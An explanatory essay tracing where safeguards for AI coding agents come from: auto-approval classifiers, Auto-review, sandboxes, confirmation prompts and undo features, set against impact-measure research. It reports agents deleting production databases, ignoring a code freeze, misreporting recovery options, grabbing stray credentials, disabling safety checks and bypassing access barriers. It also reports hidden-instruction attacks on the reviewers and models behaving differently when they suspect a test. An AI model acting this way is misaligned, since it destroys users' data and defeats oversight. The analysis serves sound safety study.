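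The 13.6% figure probably understates how well people protect their own work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They had less reason to know which files mattered, and they may have assumed that a company testing its product would not let anything bad happen. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier than average for both people and the classifier to catch. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify changing its product.

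People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no software background and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel and email. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

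Several differences could explain the higher figure. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. But reducing the number of prompts did not help. In another group, a model approved 8 harmless actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Those participants blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far.

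A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", which postponed the decision. When the prompts appeared, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan described this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 for people who would otherwise turn confirmation prompts off. A user might ask Claude Code to remove some old login code and then to "clean up old branches", a vague instruction that appears in Anthropic's incident log.

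1. The agent reads the project's files. Reading them changes nothing, so it is on a fixed allowlist and needs no further check. Users can add narrow permissions of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python script.
2. The agent removes the login code from a file in the project folder. Auto mode allows edits there without consulting the classifier.
3. The agent runs a shell command to list the branches. Shell commands go to the classifier, as do web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, under instructions to block when in doubt. Listing branches passes.
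4. The agent issues a command to delete branches on the shared server. The first stage flags it, so the second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning through it. It checks the command against the rules for what to block, then against a list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. The user never clearly asked to delete shared branches, so the classifier blocks the command.
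5. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion, sending data outside the company and turning off logs. The classifier has to judge what a command would do, even if the agent has put the dangerous part inside a script. It treats anything the user did not request as unauthorised.

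At launch, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not bias the classifier toward approving an action, and removed tool results because a web page or file might contain hidden instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

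Anthropic compared this design with two others. When the classifier also received the explanations and results, it caught fewer overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested. By August 2026 the company had made some exceptions. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a Git command that could discard unsaved work.

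### Error rates at launch

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that, among 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the slower second stage prevents most of the unnecessary interruptions.

The other test used 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that its user had not authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

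Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and after Anthropic made changes, the miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. The original 17% miss rate came from a different set of cases, so these results do not show how far it has fallen.

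Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures rely on a model's grading of the harm, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions on other plans also start in auto mode by default in more recent versions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In every mode, there are also a few actions that Claude Code does not automatically approve, including commands it recognises as deleting critical folders, though users who skip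 all other checks can turn off the prompt for those deletions too.

### Codex and Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex treats when to ask for approval and who answers as separate questions. OpenAI documents three main approval policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under "never", it does not ask, although the sandbox can still stop it. Requests go to the user by default, but since April 2026 users have been able to send them to a second agent called Auto-review.

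| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reading and editing files in the project | Only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly those that leave the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls, with a few added facts about the repository | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls |
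| Can it look things up? | No; Claude Code supplies the added facts | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The companies made opposite choices about tool results. The Codex reviewer reads these results, so it can tell where a job's name came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a further check by the user, who can approve one blocked action for a single retry. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can still refuse.

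OpenAI's auto-review also grades actions by risk. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions where policy permits. High-risk actions need clear enough authorisation from the user, and auto-review always refuses critical-risk ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Without auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 refused cases, so only 3 actions led to a question for the user. The sandbox therefore accounts for much of the reduction in prompts.

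In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, close to the 89% that Anthropic's classifier blocked in the tester study. The companies tested different cases, so the figures do not show which is better. Trębacz and colleagues warned that attackers had misled Auto-review in some tests and that it would not reliably catch a model that was hiding its intentions.

Trajectory Labs compared the two products in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. It ran each of 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so there were very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. There were more for Auto-review to prevent, since 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6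 Sol when it had full access. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

Both products judge an action before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes Caper, which instead runs each shell command in a sandbox, records its effects on files and the network, and then has a language model judge those effects. If the model rejects them, Caper rolls the command back. GoEx also runs the action first but leaves the judgement to a person.

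### The origin of the prompt

Unix had a confirmation prompt in 1979, and two-person rules are older still. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested checking risky actions with a person in 2016, so it cannot be the original source. These dates are the best evidence for where the prompt came from. The paper could have reminded agent builders of the idea, but they would already have known it from deleting files on a computer.

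The other tests add less evidence. A prompt needs only some text and a way to answer, so it contains no reused component as distinctive as Git or bubblewrap. Shavit and colleagues called approval standard practice and cited work on law, automated decisions and risk assessment to support it, which is consistent with an origin outside reinforcement learning. Codex always asks before using a connected tool that the tool's developer has labelled destructive. This resembles Gray's earlier engineering approach, in which designers decided in advance which types of action were permanent.

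Reinforcement learning has a better claim to clarifying questions than to confirmation prompts. The white paper recommended that agents ask users to clarify unclear goals, and cited research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent does not know what a person wants and has to find out. Such questions help the agent choose an action but don't give the person a chance to stop it, as a confirmation prompt does. That research is also separate from work on impact measures and safe exploration.

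### The origin of the action classifier

The classifier has a more mixed origin. Much of the structure around it, including the allowlist, the blocking rules and the boundary between trusted and untrusted services, comes from security engineering. Spam filters and firewalls had also been screening messages and requests for decades. But those tools could not determine whether "clean up old branches" gives permission to delete a colleague's work. That judgement depends on a language model, which interprets the rules and the user's request, both written in ordinary language.

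The idea of using one model to check another has a documented history in AI safety research. Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it more than two years before the company released Auto-review, and cited a 2022 paper on training models to criticise their own answers. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2022 paper after leading the work on the DeepMind gridworlds. He had therefore studied side effects in reinforcement learning before he worked on models as reviewers, but this doesn't show that the earlier work inspired the later work.

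Trębacz and colleagues described Auto-review on OpenAI's alignment blog. They wrote that their tests could be improved with techniques from AI control, a field that studies how to use models safely even if they might be working against their developers. The post and the white paper together make it likely that AI safety research contributed to the design, although Trębacz and colleagues do not say where the idea began.

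The evidence for Anthropic's classifier is weaker, because the company gave practical reasons for building it. Anthropic listed a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goals, among four possible causes of a dangerous action. But it tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of those.

Neither company's account mentions impact measures or safe exploration. Both classifiers try to block irreversible damage, so they could be acting as impact measures in effect, but neither account describes a baseline or a penalty on the agent's reward. Both classifiers also consider the user's wishes and allow some destructive actions that the user has clearly requested. Relative reachability and AUP have no term for permission, so they would penalise deleting a branch equally whether or not the user had asked for it.

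## What made companies add these safeguards when they did?

Most of these safeguards are older than the agents that now use them, so their origins don't explain why companies added them when they did. Accidents are the obvious explanation for the timing, and several companies announced changes within days of one. An accident shows only that a safeguard was missing, so the company still has to find a design elsewhere.

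### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, the agent ran commands that wiped the live database of an app belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

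In SaaStr's own account, Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and later wrote that it had panicked. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. The Stack also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

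Two weaknesses in Replit's service are clearer. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. Replit also gave the app one database for both testing and live data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced. Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

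On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post quoted by NDTV. He promised Lemkin a refund and said the company would investigate. Masad and a Replit spokesperson described several changes:

- separate databases for development and production (the live version that customers use);
- staging environments, where developers can try out a change before it goes live;
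- improvements to rollback;
- a planning mode, in which users can discuss the project without the agent changing anything;
- a requirement that the agent search Replit's documentation, so that it gives correct answers about recovery.

The separate databases were the most important change, because they would have kept the agent's commands away from the live data. Software companies had worked this way for a long time. Lemkin wrote that the first rule his chief technology officer taught him, at a company launched in 2005, was never to touch the production database. Replit has also described separate databases as standard development practice, according to Plushcap's summary of one of its engineering posts, *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Replit had originally used one database because that made changes simpler.

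The planning mode was a weaker remedy. SaaStr pointed out that it would let users keep talking to the agent during a freeze but would not enforce the freeze.

### What Replit already had in May

Replit seems to have had the idea for these safeguards before the accident, although the order of events at first suggests otherwise. On 16 May, two months before the accident, Replit (2025) announced a release that it described as "all about safety and security". It included a feature for returning to earlier versions of a project and recovering from "missteps".

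Soto (2025) explained how the feature worked in *Replit App History*, a post on the blog of Neon, which supplied Replit's databases. Replit had previously used Git to restore code, and the new version also restored the database to the same moment, typically up to seven days back. Soto's reasons for the feature included recovering from bad database changes and deleted tables, as well as letting users freely try several versions of an app. Lemkin could recover his data because Replit had already built this safeguard.

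Replit had apparently planned the separate databases as well. According to Plushcap's summary, a Replit post that Soto linked to introduced the separation and described a sandbox to stop the agent from accidentally erasing key files. The deletion probably made Replit separate the databases sooner.

In August 2025, Rubrik, a security and AI operations company, released a tool for reversing agents' changes to files, databases and code, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. The release came the month after the Replit deletion, but Rubrik had probably started developing the tool before then.

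### PocketOS and Railway

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in the code editor Cursor, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Crane, the founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a test version of the system when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that held the data.

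To do this, the agent needed permission from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, which deleted the database and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

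Railway's dashboard would have given Crane 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab announced for Railway that the API would now wait 48 hours too, and that the company had delayed the deletion of backups. Railway recovered the lost data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

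The origin of this fix is unusually clear because Railway copied it from another part of its own product. Desktop computers have used the same idea since the 1980s, in the form of a wastebasket for deleted files.

The excessive permissions violated the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended in 1975. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by type of operation. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both could be right, since the narrower tokens mainly limited which projects a program could reach rather than which operations it could perform. Railway promised to make the choice clearer.

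PocketOS also had a written rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Crane concluded that such rules are only advisory for a model, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limit. The agent in Lemkin's case ignored his freeze, which supports the same conclusion.

### Amazon's Kiro outage

The cause of a December 2025 outage at AWS is in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarised a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to the report, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

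Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The incident affected only one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon still added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

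Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions. But the two accounts largely agree on what was missing. The Financial Times reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon's fix therefore applied an ordinary form of change approval to work that had been done without it.

Software companies can also respond to accidents elsewhere. In July 2026, Prisma, which makes database tools, removed the database reset command from version 8 of its software. Madden (2026) explained in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that coding agents kept wiping production databases. Removing the command also protects data from programmers who might run it by mistake.

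These cases may overstate how much the industry relies on engineering fixes. Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's models, and Railway had no part in building the agent that called its API. Neither company could retrain the model, so each changed the part it controlled. A developer that trains its own model could change the training instead.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic does train its own models, and it also had accidents to learn from. Its internal log includes the deleted branches, an engineer's GitHub login token uploaded to an internal computing cluster, and attempts to change the structure of a production database. The company blamed all three on overeager behaviour.

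In its March 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic adapted five examples from the log to show what the action classifier should block. Apart from the branch deletion, they were:

| What the agent did | Why auto mode should block it |
|---|---|
| Met a login error and searched the computer for other access tokens | The tokens might be intended for a different task |
| Received the request "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might belong to someone else |
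| Tried to share a script through GitHub Gist, an outside service, to get help with debugging | The user might consider the script confidential |
| Failed a safety check before releasing software, then tried again with the check turned off | The release could affect systems that other people share |

Some of these actions are irreversible, such as disclosing a confidential script to a stranger. Searching for tokens, however, destroys nothing by itself. Anthropic was concerned at least as much with whether the user had authorised an action as with whether anyone could undo it.

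The search for tokens closely resembles what happened at PocketOS the following month, so Anthropic had described that kind of failure before it became a public scandal. However, auto mode is a feature of Claude Code, and Crane was using Cursor.

Incidents can affect what a safeguard blocks as well as when a company adds it. Auto mode's default rules forbid agents to scan credential stores for usable tokens or to modify jobs they did not create. These rules match the log so closely that the incidents probably helped Anthropic decide what to block. But the incidents don't explain why Anthropic chose to have a model judge each action. It could instead have written fixed rules for a program to apply, required a second person's approval, or trained Claude with a penalty for side effects.

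### OpenAI's safeguards in 2023

Some safeguards arrived before any well-known case of an agent destroying a customer's data. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced a code interpreter that let ChatGPT run Python programs. TechCrunch reported that the interpreter ran in a "sandboxed, firewalled environment" from the start.

OpenAI released plugins gradually and gave security as the reason. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that plugins could lead to harmful or unintended actions and give malicious users new options. The company had worked with red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI may also have had private incidents like those in Anthropic's log, even though there was no public accident. Still, security engineers had for decades isolated programs that run other people's code, so a company did not need an accident to know that it should do the same.

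Confirmation prompts also came early. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes a setting that lets developers mark an operation as "consequential". ChatGPT must then ask the user each time before running it and cannot offer an "always allow" button. OpenAI's example is booking and paying for a hotel room. OpenAI presented these controls as a way to give developers and users more say over what the system did.

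The setting existed by November 2023, when a developer using the name adamaltman published a script for it. OpenAI's white paper on agents, which includes advice about approving large payments, came out in December, so it cannot have been the source of the setting. Colleagues could still have discussed the same ideas before either appeared.

Microsoft used the same setting in its 365 Copilot assistant, where the defaults are a better clue to the design's origin because they depend on the type of request sent over HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic. Copilot normally offers "always allow" for GET requests, which retrieve information, but not for POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests, which can change it. Microsoft advises developers to require a prompt every time an action has "side effects" in the outside system.

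Researchers on impact measures use the term "side effects", but web engineers had already connected it with warnings to users. The 1999 HTTP specification treated GET requests as safe and suggested that browsers present requests such as POST and DELETE differently, so that users would know they were requesting a potentially unsafe action. It also said that even a GET request might have side effects, and that users could not be held responsible for effects they had not requested.

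## Did reinforcement learning research leave any mark on shipped agents?

OpenAI's 2023 white paper on agents cites reinforcement learning research. That citation is better evidence of influence than a company's use of the phrase "side effects", which web engineers were using in 1999.

### The least disruptive action

Users rarely spell out everything they want, so Shavit and colleagues advised developers to give agents default preferences, such as assuming that users would rather keep their money. They suggested that an agent with no information about a particular user could lean towards the least disruptive actions that would still achieve its goal. They cited *Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks*, a 2020 paper by Krakovna, Orseau and three others, for this suggestion.

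The 2020 paper proposes an impact measure that gives the agent extra reward, while it works on its present task, for remaining able to do other tasks that somebody might set later. If one of those tasks is to put flowers in a vase, the agent loses the reward for that task if it breaks the vase. To stop the agent from interfering with people to keep future tasks possible, the method ignores any task that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a baseline course, such as doing nothing.

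The citation shows that at least one of the white paper's authors knew about impact measures and thought them relevant to commercial agents. This is a small but documented influence, so the strong claim that the research "contributed nothing" is false if it covers published advice as well as products. But the citation doesn't show that the research changed any agent. Shavit and colleagues called their rule a "common-sense heuristic", which suggests they would have recommended it without the cited paper. That paper is the only work on impact measures among their 63 references, which don't include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

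The white paper also does not use the research paper's method. An agent can follow the white paper's advice without a baseline, a set of future tasks or any extra reward. The white paper avoids recommending ways to train models because practice was changing so quickly, and it lists as an open question which harms training could reduce. It does share one piece of advice with the theory, but that advice is ordinary enough that an office manager might give it to a new assistant.

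### Researchers who joined the companies

Research can also influence products through the people who did it. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", later co-founded Anthropic, and Amodei is its chief executive. Another co-author, John Schulman, had co-founded OpenAI the year before the paper came out. Senior people at both companies had therefore described the side-effects problem in print long before either company sold a coding agent.

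Richard Ngo is a closer link to the white paper. He co-wrote the 2020 paper on future tasks and was working on AI governance at OpenAI when the white paper appeared. He could easily have suggested the citation, but he did not co-write the white paper and is not thanked in it. Shavit and colleagues also cited two papers on how agents can learn what people want. Pieter Abbeel, who had worked on safe exploration for the simulated Mars rover, co-wrote both. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of one, later worked with Turner on AUP.

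Some of these researchers carried an idea from reinforcement learning into commercial products. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three others published a method for training agents from people's preferences between pairs of short video clips, and AI companies later used preference training for their language models. Two of the other three, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, also co-wrote the gridworlds and relative reachability papers, so people who understood side effects had helped bring reinforcement learning research into products. There is no comparable record of anyone doing the same with an impact measure. The overlap in people is better evidence that the companies knew the theory than that they applied it.

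### "Side effects" in the companies' rules for their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave, included "controlling side effects" among the ways to limit the damage when a model makes a mistake during a task. In March 2026, OpenAI said that agents have to fill in details their instructions leave out, while being careful about side effects in the real world.

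OpenAI rearranged its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented five underlying values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found that the new version had moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, reserved for OpenAI's own rules, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference because users could already authorise side effects.

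The principle differs from an impact measure in two ways. The designer of an impact measure sets the weight of the penalty, and the user has no say in it. An impact measure also contains nothing about communication, so even a robot with a perfectly tuned penalty would have no reason to tell anyone that it had broken a vase.

The October version also adds a root-level rule that a model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when its task looks like a simulation or a test. The theory of impact measures has no equivalent, since the agents in the gridworlds could not consider whether their environment was real. The rule more likely came from recent experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model often considered that its surroundings might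 be simulated. The institute also noted that, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task.

In its equivalent document, the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because stopping for a person's confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic also suggests that Claude avoid unnecessary waiting by making its choices clear and reversible. It offers both points as practical advice and credits neither to a field of research.

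This shared wording is too common to identify a source. Programmers, web engineers and reinforcement learning researchers all talk about side effects, and anyone who has supervised other people's work would tell them to be careful before deleting things. The documents also describe what the companies want their models to do, which differs from what the models actually do. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quoted OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

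### Training Codex to leave the user's edits alone

Caution that comes from training is hard to see in a finished product, but OpenAI has described some of its training in system cards. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try such commands when they came across changes the user had made during the task.

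OpenAI dealt with this during reinforcement learning. It added a second model that played the part of the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. If the agent finished the task without reverting those edits, it received a reward. In outline:

reward = reward for the coding task + bonus if the user's edits survive

The company also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. A score of 1 would mean the model always did both.

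| Model | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the first model in the table that OpenAI described as having this training, and it scored only slightly better than the model before it. OpenAI (2025) discussed data-destructive actions again in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new instructions in the Codex program that tell the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. Each model also differed from the last in many other ways, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

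OpenAI ran into the problem that Krakovna and her colleagues called interference and illustrated with the sushi on the conveyor belt. If a user rewrites a heading while an agent is fixing a bug in the same file, the starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to restore the old heading, whereas the inaction baseline penalises it for doing so.

An impact measure with the right baseline would therefore have discouraged the behaviour that OpenAI wanted to stop. OpenAI's bonus discourages it without a baseline, because the simulated user's edits are known and a program only has to check whether they are still there. The bonus is also much narrower, since it gives the agent no direct reason to spare a folder that nobody has edited. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warned about this case-by-case approach.

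OpenAI said it added the training because of what it had observed in Codex. It most likely ran into the interference problem in practice and solved that instance of it, independently arriving at something that resembles the theory.

### A broader penalty in GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI's training covered more than conflicting edits. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra learned the Model Spec by working through many examples of its principles in practice. The company also trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages.

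OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. It deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but every task could be completed safely. The percentages below show how often each model caused an unwanted outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
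|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did better without the written policy than Sol did with it, so a good deal of the caution now seems to be in the model itself. But the policy, a page of instructions, was enough on its own to stop Sol's destructive actions in these tests. It reduced that kind of mistake as much as the changes between the two models did.

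OpenAI also penalised Astra during training for cheating and unauthorised actions across many kinds of task. To test whether this training generalised, it gave Astra extremely hard hacking exercises and hid a second copy of the answer on a neighbouring system outside the exercise. Sol made a serious attack on that system 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, although OpenAI had not trained Astra on exercises with this kind of trap.

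OpenAI's general method is to penalise a broad class of bad behaviour wherever it appears, then test for it somewhere new. This resembles an idea from reinforcement learning theory. Besides designing an impact measure by hand, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested learning one by training an agent on many tasks, so that its avoidance of side effects would transfer to new ones.

OpenAI penalised actions that nobody had authorised, whereas an impact measure penalises large changes. Deleting an entire database at the user's clear request would be authorised but would still be a large change. The system card mentions no baseline and no measure of what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Reinforcement learning consists of rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour, and researchers had been doing that for decades before anyone proposed an impact measure.

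A shipped agent's trained reluctance to make unauthorised purchases is a working safeguard, and the method behind it came from machine learning, not from operations or security engineering. The weak claim that all the working mechanisms came from engineering therefore needs an exception for training, even though the method doesn't appear to have come from work on impact measures or safe exploration.

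How well the training works is less certain. In another OpenAI test, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra still did so in 19%. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff, a monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. That category includes deleting data from cloud storage without asking. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these replays, against 2.8% for Sol, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on suspecting a test. The improvement was about the same when OpenAI left those cases out, though a model can also suspect a test without writing it down.

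Anthropic documented similar overeager actions by its own models in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A few weeks later it introduced auto mode, which uses a check outside the model to block such actions.

### Would an impact measure block the same actions?

Auto mode's action classifier is the safeguard that comes closest to doing what an impact measure was meant to do. Anthropic instructs it to judge an action by its real-world impact, and the first group of default rules covers irreversible loss. The classifier produces a verdict, while impact measures produce a number, but that difference would hardly matter if they agreed about every action.

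The table compares auto mode's default rules with what relative reachability and AUP would probably do, given their formulas.

| Action | Relative reachability | AUP | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a colleague's branch after a vague request | Penalty | Penalty | Blocks |
| Searches for login tokens meant for another task, and finds one | No penalty | Penalty | Blocks |
| Loosens its own permission settings | No penalty | Penalty | Blocks |
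| Posts a confidential script on an outside website | Depends on how the designer describes the world | Depends on the auxiliary goals | Blocks |

AUP matches auto mode better than relative reachability does, because it penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. A new access token or a looser permission destroys nothing, but it lets an agent achieve many goals it couldn't before. Turner and his colleagues penalized gains to keep agents from disabling their off-switches, and auto mode's rules against turning off logs and changing the agent's own permissions serve much the same purpose.

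This overlap is the best functional argument that the theory identified something important. It isn't good evidence that the rules came from the theory, because security engineers had their own reasons for every one of them. An intruder who breaks into a computer typically looks for passwords, gains wider permissions, turns off the logs and leaves a way back in. Anthropic's headings for the rules use the security terms "security posture" and "trust boundaries". The post calls the extent of the possible damage the "blast radius", operations engineers' term for how far a failure can spread. "Side effect" appears once, describing a benefit of the classifier's design.

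The two approaches produce different results once the user has given permission, a factor neither formula includes. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudged permission, so an impact measure would not have helped the classifier avoid them.

Both approaches must balance missed harm against needless caution. The designer of an impact measure sets that balance with a single number, β or λ. Anthropic set it with the classifier's two stages. Adding the second stage prevented most of the needless blocks, but the classifier then missed 17% of real overeager actions, up from 6.6%. Spam filters involve the same compromise, so it isn't evidence of where the design came from.

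### A learned blocker from 2017

A better match for the action classifier comes from safe exploration. In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans wanted a reinforcement learning agent to learn without ever causing a catastrophe, even at the start of training. Their method had three stages:

1. A person watches the agent as it learns. When the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action, a safe one takes its place and the agent receives a penalty.
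2. The system records every decision the person makes, and the researchers train a second model, the blocker, to imitate those decisions.
3. Once the blocker is accurate enough, it takes over and the person stops watching.

The researchers tried this on Atari video games, with a person supervising for about four hours. When catastrophes were simple to recognise, the blocker prevented all of them and the agent learned as well as before. When they were more complicated, the blocker reduced their number but did not eliminate them, because the agent reached situations where the blocker made mistakes. The researchers also estimated that more realistic environments would require far more human labour than anyone could supply.

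Anthropic similarly describes its classifier as a substitute for a human approver. In both designs, a separate model reviews each action before it happens, and the agent carries on after a refusal. The 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Saunders and his colleagues also recorded a person's refusals.

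| | *Trial without Error* | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| How the reviewer learns what to block | Training on one person's decisions | Written rules, which a general language model applies |
| Use of people's refusals | To train the blocker | To test the classifier |
| What follows a block | A safe action replaces the blocked one, and the agent receives a penalty | The agent receives the reason and looks for another approach |
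| Does the user's request matter? | No | Yes |

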